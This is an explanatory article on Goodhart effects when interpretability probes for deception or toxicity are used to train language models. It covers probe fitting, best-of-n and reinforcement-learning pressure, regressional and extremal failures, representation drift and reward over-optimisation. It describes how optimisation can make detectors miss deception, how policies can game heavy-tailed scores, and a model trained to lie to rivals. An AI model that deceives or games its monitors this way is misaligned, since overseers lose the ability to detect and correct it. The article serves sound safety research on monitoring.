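# Goodhart effects on interpretability detectors used as training targets: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

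## How an internal detector becomes a training target

An interpretability detector is a function that takes a neural network's internal activations and returns a score for some property, such as whether a language model's answer is deceptive, is toxic or contains an invented fact. Developers mostly use detectors to monitor finished models. Some researchers also train models on the scores, because activations may reveal properties that are hard to judge from the text. Others think detectors should stay out of training altogether. The risk, known in economics as Goodhart's law, is that a measure that tracks something well may stop doing so once people optimise the measure. How a detector might fail in this way depends on what it computes and where in training its score is used.

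### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that, in Google's Gemma 3 family, each vector has 1,152 entries in the 1-billion-parameter model and 5,376 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The most common kind of detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit on activations to recover one fact about the text.

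Fitting a probe for deceptive answers starts with labelled examples. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 such examples. Each has background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that the background facts directly contradict. In one example, the facts include a glitch that made an entertainment app recommend age-inappropriate content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful answer describes the glitch, while the deceptive one denies any unusual incident and mentions that app usage is up 12 percent.

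Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, fitted their probe on the same dataset. They ran each question and answer through a model, recorded the activation h at the middle layer for the last token of the answer, and attached the label 1 if the answer was deceptive and 0 if it was truthful. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w, as long as h, and a single number b, which together give a score:

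p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives p ≈ 0.88, and −2 gives p ≈ 0.12. Fitting chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which adds −log p for each deceptive example and −log(1 − p) for each truthful one, so confident mistakes increase it the most. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

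Probes vary in their architecture and in how they combine activations across tokens. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) averaged the activations over all tokens of a response before scoring it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks that weight some tokens more than others. Wehner and Fritz fitted each toxicity probe on only 500 responses.

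To act on p, someone must choose a threshold τ and flag every answer that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the share of lies caught (the true positive rate) at values from 60 to 99 percent, and reported what share of truthful answers the probe then flagged (the false positive rate).

AUROC, or AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly drawn deceptive answer above a randomly drawn truthful one. It doesn't depend on any threshold. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three truthful ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Since only the order of the scores counts, AUROC can stay high while a deployed detector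 stops working. If all six scores were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would flag nothing.

A high AUROC also doesn't prove that the labels capture the right thing. Kumar obtained deceptive examples by instructing models to answer falsely, and leaves open whether a probe fitted on them would recognise deception that models were not instructed to produce. The answers in DolusChat were generated by other models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a model's activations may differ when it produces the lie itself.

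### Four uses of the same probe

Once someone has fitted the deception probe, it is just a function, and a developer can couple it to the model loosely or tightly.

Monitoring is the loosest way to couple a detector to a model. The probe runs alongside a deployed model, and a score above the threshold τ triggers a response such as a refusal or a check by a more compute-intensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that probes for cyberattack misuse already run in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The score may affect what a user sees, but it does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

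In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, the probe scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the lowest deception score. The weights again stay unchanged, but the answers that reach the user can differ a good deal from the model's typical ones. On average, the lowest of n scores falls at the 1/(n + 1) quantile of the model's own score distribution, so with n = 32 the selected answer is around the third percentile. Increasing n adds optimisation pressure, but selection can only return answers that the original model was able to write.

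Reinforcement learning removes that limit. It treats the model as a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each output y for a prompt x. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. A developer can turn the deception score p into a penalty by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used probes to supply a positive reward. The policy had to retract or correct its own hallucinated claims, and a probe estimated the probability that the repair had worked. The reward was that estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. The same reward probes were used for best-of-n selection at test time, with n as high as 256, and related probes detected the hallucinations, so one system combined monitoring, selection and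 reinforcement learning.

Most such training includes a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which discourages the policy from straying too far from a reference model π₀, often the model as it stood before training. Cundy and Gleave write the quantity that training maximises as

J(y, x) = R(y, x) − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x))

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The same β can permit quite different amounts of drift in different models, so Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed a target of 0.15 for the divergence itself and let the coefficient adjust during training. The penalty concerns outputs only. A model could rearrange its activations considerably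 at no cost in KL, so long as it went on assigning the same probabilities to the same text.

A probe can also influence reinforcement learning indirectly, through the training labels. In the protocol that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, the probe's flags determine which answers go to an expensive, reliable labeller. The resulting preferences train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Wehner and Fritz instead used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. For each prompt, they sampled five responses and marked the one with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected.

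The tightest coupling puts the probe inside the loss function, the quantity that training minimises by following its gradient. Wehner and Fritz did this too, with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary cost of predicting the next token badly and λ weights the probe's score. They kept the probe's own parameters fixed and let the gradient pass through it into the language model. For a linear probe on raw activations, the gradient of p with respect to h is p(1 − p)w, so each step pushes the activations straight against the probe's direction w. Reinforcement learning gives the optimiser much less to go on. It supplies a number for each finished answer and no indication of which change in the activations would have lowered that number. In Wehner and Fritz's set-up, moreover, the text in each training batch comes from a fixed dataset. The probe term on a given batch can therefore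 fall only if the model starts to encode the same words differently.

### Frozen models, held-out probes and retrained probes

Training changes a model's activations, so a probe fitted on the old ones may no longer work on the new ones. Researchers respond by controlling which model supplies the activations and by checking the trained model with other probes.

In frozen-model scoring, the trained policy writes an answer, an unchanged copy of the original model processes the text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues computed their training rewards this way, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used the original model's activations when they scored their trained policies. The policy cannot improve its score by encoding deception differently in its own activations, because the probe never receives them. It can still improve its score by writing different text, which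 might be honest or might be deceptive in a form that the probe misses.

A held-out probe targets the same property but plays no part in training. Wehner and Fritz kept two, fitted on separate subsets of the data, to check whether the model had changed only with respect to the probe in its loss. They also fitted two retrained probes from scratch on the model's activations after training, to test whether the property was still linearly readable. If a retrained probe works where the original fails, the model still encodes the property but in a different way, which is one form of representation drift. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a similar check and found that using a retrained probe changed their reported rates of undetected deception by no more than the variation between runs.

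### Goodhart's law and its four effects

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it to control something. He had seen this happen to an apparently stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, which he helped estimate around 1970. The Bank used the relation as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending, and within a couple of years the relation broke down. Goodhart thought this was largely because the new policy had changed how banks competed for deposits.

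A Goodhart effect requires a goal V, a proxy U that correlates with V, and a process that optimises U in place of V. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. For the deception probe, V is honesty and U can be 1 − p, where p is the probe's deception score, so a higher U looks better. Before training, answers with high U are mostly honest. A Goodhart effect has occurred if optimising U weakens that link.

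Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2017 that such links break in at least four ways, and MIRI's *New paper* gives short definitions of them:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, U = V + X, so choosing a high U also chooses a high X, and V tends to be lower than U suggests.
- Extremal: very high values of U occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the correlation, and there it may not hold.
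- Causal: U and V correlate because V causes U, or because something else causes both, so raising U by some other path does nothing for V.
- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal W, aware that U is the target, makes high U coincide with W and so stops it from coinciding with V.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the four Goodhart effects by what each one requires. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, such as keeping every option whose proxy value exceeds a cut-off. Causal effects need an intervention, which changes the system that produced the correlation. Adversarial effects need a second agent, which may act by causing any of the other three. Best-of-n selection with an unchanged model is only selection, while training with gradients through the probe is an intervention because it changes the activations the probe scores. It is less clear whether a model in training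 can count as a second agent. The effects often occur together, so a single drop in a detector's accuracy may have more than one cause.

The four effects differ in their remedies and in the damage they do. More accurate detectors reduce regressional error, and limits on how far the policy may move, such as a KL penalty, guard against extremal effects. Causal effects call for a change in how the score reaches the model, such as scoring with a frozen model. Nobody has a dependable general remedy for adversarial effects. Regressional error makes answers picked by a noisy score look better than they are, but the detector stays as accurate as before on the model's ordinary answers. A causal or adversarial effect can keep the detector's scores low whether or not the model deceives.

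## Regressional effects: choosing by a noisy detector score

An answer chosen for its high detector score is probably better than average, but its score is probably also too high. The size of the overestimate, and whether choosing by the score still helps, depend on how the detector's errors are distributed.

### How much of a high score is noise

Write the score as U = V + X, where V is how honest an answer really is and X is the detector's error. For the deception probe, a convenient choice of U is the total w·h + b with its sign reversed, because that total has no upper or lower limit, unlike p. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σX. An answer with score u and honesty v must then have an error of u − v, so the density of v, given the score, is proportional to

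exp(−v²/2σV²) · exp(−(u − v)²/2σX²)

The exponent is quadratic in v, which makes this another normal distribution, and its mean lies where the density peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives v/σV² = (u − v)/σX². Solving for v gives the shrinkage formula:

E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σX²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in honesty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula for reward models and shows that it also holds approximately for noise with any distribution, as long as the noise stays within a narrow range.

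Take σV = 1 and σX = 0.5, and let the developer choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The fraction σV²/(σV² + σX²) is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.118. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, so the top score averages 1.766 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97. The expected honesty of the chosen answer is 0.8 × 1.97 ≈ 1.58. The other 0.39 is noise, so the score overstates the answer's honesty by a quarter on average. An answer picked at random would have an expected honesty of 0, and one picked with a perfect detector would average 1.77, so the noisy detector still achieves 89 percent of the possible gain.

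More noise raises the top score and lowers the quality of the answer behind it:

| Noise σX | Average top score of 16 | Average honesty of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

A team that compared detectors by the scores of their winning answers would therefore prefer the worst detector. Drawing more answers improves the winning answer but also widens the gap between its score and its true value. With 1,000 answers and σX = 0.5, the winning answer's score averages 3.62 and its true value averages 2.90.

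Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. That option's true value tends to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours overestimates. With three equally good options and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap is 0.85. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart, so the gap is largest when the options hardly differ. If a model gives sixteen equally honest answers to a prompt, the top-scoring answer's lead is entirely due to detector error.

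### Filtering with a yes-or-no detector

The same effect can look alarming when a detector only flags or passes a transcript, as many do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the detector catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 90 deceptive and 45 honest transcripts. The developer deletes these and keeps 865, of which 10 are deceptive, so the share of deceptive transcripts falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

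If someone now tests the detector on the remaining 865 transcripts, it catches none of the 10 deceptive ones, because the developer kept only transcripts that it had passed. Its recall, the share of deceptive cases that it catches, has dropped from 90 percent to zero, although no model changed or learned to hide anything. On a fresh batch of transcripts from the same model, it would again catch about 90 percent. A fall in measured recall is therefore not by itself evidence of evasion, because the detector may already have filtered the test transcripts.

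Continuous scores show a milder version. In the example with σX = 0.5, the correlation between score and honesty is 0.89 over all answers but only about 0.53 among the top 1 percent. Selection still worked well, since those top answers have an average honesty of 2.38. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove that for normal variables the correlation among selected items goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the goal keeps growing, which they call the benign case. A low correlation among the best-scoring answers is therefore weak evidence that choosing them was a mistake.

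### When choosing the top score stops helping

Under the shrinkage formula, expected honesty rises linearly with the score, so a developer who only wants the best available answer should pick the one with the highest score, however noisy the detector is. This argument assumes that the error is independent of honesty, that very large errors are extremely rare, and that the developer uses the score only to select among answers.

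Independence is the least believable of these assumptions. A probe may be accurate on plain admissions and erratic on vague small talk, so the size of its error depends on the kind of answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much this can matter with a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The detector is unbiased at every level of V and makes no error on the best answers. Yet almost all extremely high scores come from middling answers with large positive errors, since an error of 10 is far more likely than a V of 10. The paper puts the limit of the expected V at 0, but a calculation from the normal tails gives 1, because answers with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, the gain stops. With the same noise on every answer,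 the gain would have continued without limit, so making the detector more accurate on excellent answers alone has made hard selection less useful.

Dependence isn't always so damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the error and the goal be jointly normal with covariance c, and the expected goal beyond a high threshold m becomes approximately

m · (σV² + c) / (σV² + σX² + 2c)

This still rises with m as long as σV² + c is positive, which means the score correlates positively with the goal. The counterexample fails differently, because its noise is large for some answers and absent for others.

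Experiments on reward models also suggest that the argument fails somewhere in practice. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then used the smaller models' scores to select answers or to train a model to produce them. With more optimisation, the large model's score rose and then fell. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise that fits the formula can't produce a fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, meaning that the optimised answers were unlike those the small models had learned from. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and value. The two explanations are compatible, because errors on unfamiliar text can grow large and also favour bad answers.

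Best-of-n satisfies the assumption about selection because it doesn't change the error in each answer's score. Reinforcement learning also leaves the score of any given text unchanged if a frozen model does the scoring. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between the small models' scores and the large model's score under both methods. Training with gradients through the probe changes the activations, so the old distribution of X no longer describes the detector's errors, and the formula doesn't apply.

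### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that later grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, explains how the tails affect what produces a very high U. Among normal values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 lie above 5, so a very high U most likely combines some real value with some error. Under heavy tails, one enormous contribution is more likely than two moderately large ones, so a very high U usually has a single cause. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, that cause is almost always error.

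Suppose a detector's score is V plus an error, where V = 1 for honest answers and V = −1 for deceptive ones, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. For a threshold u above 2, an honest answer is ((u + 1)/(u − 1))³ times as likely as a deceptive one to score above u. At a threshold of 3 this ratio is 8, which makes the detector quite useful. At 100 it is 1.06, so the selected answers are hardly more honest than the model's average answer. If the errors were normally distributed, the ratio would instead grow without limit as the threshold rose.

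A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. With the same errors, about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy could write such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behave like the original model. Its average score would rise by about 1 or more, while its KL divergence would be only about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.014. That is less than a tenth of the 0.15 that Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed in their lie-detector training. A higher cut-off would give the same rise with an even smaller divergence. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

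Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value V is light-tailed, these policies gain practically none of it. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets V grow without bound. The failure is only a possibility because, as they note, policies with tiny divergence are one family among many high-scoring ones, and the course of training determines which the model reaches.

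They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimisation achieves nothing, so the trained policy is no more honest than the original. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this case "weak" and use "strong" for cases where optimisation does harm. Optimisation can do harm here only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the goal is lowest. Raising the threshold then drives the expected goal to its minimum, and in one version each doubling of the threshold cuts it to a quarter.

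Whether probes have errors like this is an empirical question, and Kwa and colleagues took their measurements on reward models. They scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. The distribution of scores for random token strings was harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

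The same may be true of linear probes, because a reward model of this kind, much like a probe, ends in a single score computed from the network's activations. A probe also sums more than a thousand weighted entries, and sums of many small, roughly independent errors tend towards a normal distribution, though a few entries with occasional huge values could prevent this. So light tails seem more likely than heavy ones on ordinary text, but this is an inference from reward models, not a measurement of probes.

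The sigmoid function gives further protection, but only in training. Since p lies between 0 and 1, a penalty of λp can't change the reward by more than λ, so a rare answer can't gain enough reward to offset its rarity, as it did in the example above. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The sigmoid doesn't protect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. The sigmoid leaves that order unchanged, so an answer with an extreme total is still chosen.

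### Correcting for the noise

Calibration replaces the raw score with the average honesty of answers that get that score, which a developer can estimate by labelling a sample of ordinary answers. In the best-of-16 example, this means reporting 1.58 instead of 1.97. Calibration doesn't change which answer is chosen if every answer has the same amount of noise, but it can if the noise varies. An answer that scores 2.4 with σX = 1 has an expected honesty of 1.2, while one that scores 2.0 with σX = 0.5 has an expected honesty of 1.6. This may matter for probes that average over tokens, because averages over short answers are usually noisier, which gives short answers a disproportionate share of extreme scores. The correction depends on the quality of the labelled sample, and it fails if the selected answers are of a kind that the sample didn't contain.

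A more accurate detector picks better answers on average. In the example, halving the noise from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the expected honesty of the chosen answer from 1.58 to 1.71. One way to make a detector more accurate is to train it on more labelled data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that all of them improved with more data after that.

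A second detector, U₂ = V + X₂, can check the first if their errors are independent. The developer chooses an answer with the first detector, then scores it with the second. Because the choice didn't depend on X₂, the second score averages 1.58, the true average of V for answers chosen this way, and the developer doesn't need to know σV or σX. Researchers use held-out test data for the same reason. In the yes-or-no example, a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would catch 9 of the 10 remaining deceptive transcripts, but it would also flag about 43 honest ones.

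Averaging the two detectors' scores before choosing would raise the expected honesty to 1.67, but it would leave no independent score to check the result. Fully independent errors are also hard to get. Fitting the detectors on separate subsets of the data, as Wehner and Fritz did, makes the errors from small samples largely independent, but not the errors that all the subsets share, such as those from a mistaken way of labelling. If half of the error variance in the best-of-16 example were common to both detectors, the second would score the chosen answer at 1.78, and half of the overstatement would go unnoticed.

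### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original proposal, objects that regressional effects are too general to be called Goodhart effects. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that becomes worse once people aim at it. The tallest person probably isn't the best basketball player, because height is an imperfect guide to ability, but choosing players by height doesn't make it a poorer guide. On this view, the shortfall is an ordinary result of imperfect measurement, and the post suggests keeping Goodhart's name for failures that go beyond it.

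Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as the simplest and most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure can avoid it. Their definition of a Goodhart effect requires the link between proxy and goal to collapse. The correlation does fall among the selected answers, but it doesn't fall on the model's ordinary answers, so the objection that nothing has broken is right there. The category is still useful for detectors because it lets us estimate how large a shortfall noise alone should produce. For example, if the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 1.97, noise fully explains a true value of 1.58, but a true value of 0.5 means that something else has gone wrong.

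## Extremal effects: activations unlike those the detector was fitted on

A probe is fitted on a limited set of examples. An extremal effect occurs when optimisation produces answers or activations unlike those examples, where the relationship between the probe's score and the goal is different. A higher score can then mean a worse answer. Noise alone makes the top scores too optimistic, but higher-scoring answers are usually still better.

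### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal effect. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that is nearly right where people observed it, but selection moves to a region where the omitted details matter. A typical case is a low-degree polynomial fitted to data whose higher-order terms were too small to notice. In a change of regime, the proxy may be exactly right where people observed it, but a different relationship holds beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the usual relation between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds.

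To see how insufficiency works, suppose that an answer's honesty depends on its score as V = U − 0.1U², that all labelled answers have scores between −1 and 1, and that the developer treats U as an estimate of V. The error is 0.1U², which is at most 0.1 on the labelled answers. If their scores are evenly spread, U and V have a correlation of 0.999, and an ordinary validation test would find nothing wrong. Further out, the neglected term takes over:

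| Score U | True value V | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −20 | 40 |

V peaks at U = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2U, is zero, and by U = 10 the whole gain is gone. Best-of-n would probably never reach U = 5. If the model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 answers scores about 1.6 on average, while a score of 5 is ten standard deviations above the mean. Training could reach 5 by shifting the whole distribution.

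A linear probe makes this kind of simplification by design. Its total w·h + b changes by the same amount for each unit the activation moves along w, whether the activation is among the fitting examples or far outside them. Suppose honest examples have totals around −3 and deceptive ones around 3. An activation with a total of −30 gets a deception probability of about 10⁻¹³, although the developer has never labelled anything like it. If the true boundary between honest and deceptive activations curves, the probe's flat boundary may fit the examples well but be badly wrong far from them.

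A change of regime might occur if the policy stopped writing ordinary sentences. When a model repeats words or switches to another language, the component of its activations along w may reflect something unrelated to honesty. Labelled answers from the ordinary range would not reveal this change, however many were collected. In the quadratic case, the same formula holds everywhere, so enough of these answers would reveal its second term. With label noise of 0.5, that term would be two standard errors above zero after about 1,100 examples, more than twice as many as Wehner and Fritz used for each toxicity probe.

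### A fall that noise can't explain

Garrabrant uses a truncated normal distribution to illustrate how extremal effects differ from regressional ones. U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, but only points within a circle around the origin are possible. With standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 3, only about 3 percent of the original distribution lies outside the circle, and the correlation among the remaining points is still about 0.77.

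Without the circle, the average V at a score of U is 0.8U, so it keeps rising with the score. With the circle, the average is 0.80 at a score of 1 and about 1.45 at 2.1, but only 0.58 at 2.9. As the score approaches 3, the circle forces V toward 0. Only about one answer in a million scores above 2.9, so these answers hardly affect the overall correlation. A developer who sampled a few dozen answers would see the score working well, but would end up near the edge of the circle after sampling many millions, where the limit on possible answers matters more than the correlation.

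Activations may have similar limits. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so a larger component along w shrinks the rest of the activation, which has to encode everything else.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes often fail on new data even without any optimisation. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a deception probe using about 200 simple factual statements. Gemma 2 9B processed each statement twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one, and the probe was trained to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. The researchers then tested the probe on ten datasets in which the model wrote its own answers.

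The general probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a dataset where prompts explicitly told the model to lie, and 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set of questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. When Natarajan and colleagues instead fitted a probe on 80 percent of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore did separate honest from deceptive answers, but in ways the general probe missed. A probe fitted within one dataset can also rely on quirks of that dataset, so 0.993 may overstate how well probes can detect deception itself.

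Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair used in fitting explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5 percent. Picking the best instructions for each dataset with hindsight raised the average AUROC to 0.797, while the best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds to telling the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

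*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates a similar confusion in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The training used no detector. The prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so the probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter.

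A probe fitted to recover the true bit from ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, measured at the model's final layer and averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe measures. Because they are always opposite with rivals, the first probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994 there. This is model insufficiency, because one linear function works for both kinds of conversation and the ally data were too narrow to identify it.

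Checking the probe on more ally conversations wouldn't have helped. In Jayabahu's related test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both perfectly accurate on allies had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Narrow fitting doesn't always produce a reversal, though. In two models that gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

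The mixed probe's success also has limits. It was fitted on about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may only recover a copy of the input. It also required labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Still, if someone used the ally-only probe as a training target, its output would be reversed in rival conversations before optimisation began.

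### Drift from ordinary training

Training can also change a model's activations on familiar text so that they no longer resemble those the detector was fitted on. Optimising the detector's score is one cause of this representation drift, but almost any further training can cause it too. If a probe would have lost the same accuracy without anyone optimising its score, the loss isn't a Goodhart effect.

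Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured this loss on two models, using probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan froze each probe and retested it after routine model updates, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, reduced the median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 0.037, and 43 percent of those probes lost at least 0.05. Across all updates, 57 percent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8 percent of the probes for requests that a model should refuse.

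Most of the information was still in the updated model's activations, since retraining the probe on them recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost accuracy. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same text through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The original probe then scored the mapped activations. In a separate test, this method repaired all 111 degraded probes.

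Drift can also be much faster. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that a similar map restored them in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered about half of the loss, and the rest required stretching or shearing them as well. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples can also reduce the problem. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals, while probes using such reference examples lost less than 0.05 on average.

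But large changes inside a model don't always harm a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used for fitting. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to w, and such changes don't affect a probe's score.

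Changing the prompts reduced the probes' performance far more than changing the model did. On the base models, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the original kind of prompt and 0.669 to 0.840 on prompts from a different benchmark. Thresholds carried over even less well. One that caught 90 percent of unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19 to 34 percent in the new one.

Detector pressure differs from ordinary drift partly in its direction. Gradients through a probe push activations straight along w, so a small change can shift the probe's total a lot. In the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama 3.1 8B, a step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the total by only 1/64 as much. Ordinary training isn't random, but there is no particular reason for it to favour w. Tsatsos found that after training on another model's reasoning, the safety direction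 had rotated by a similar amount to 38 other directions built from labels unrelated to safety.

A training run can produce both kinds of shift at once. Wehner and Fritz found that probes lost accuracy even when a text classifier supplied the training signal, so a fall in a probe's AUROC is hard to interpret without a comparison run that doesn't use the detector. Scoring with a frozen model removes drift from the score, which leaves unfamiliar text as the main source of extremal effects.

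### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of how a proxy fails under increasing pressure are those of Gao and colleagues, whose large reward model, the goal, had 6 billion parameters and whose proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The goal's score R, relative to its starting value, fitted two formulas:

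Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly the gains decline. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

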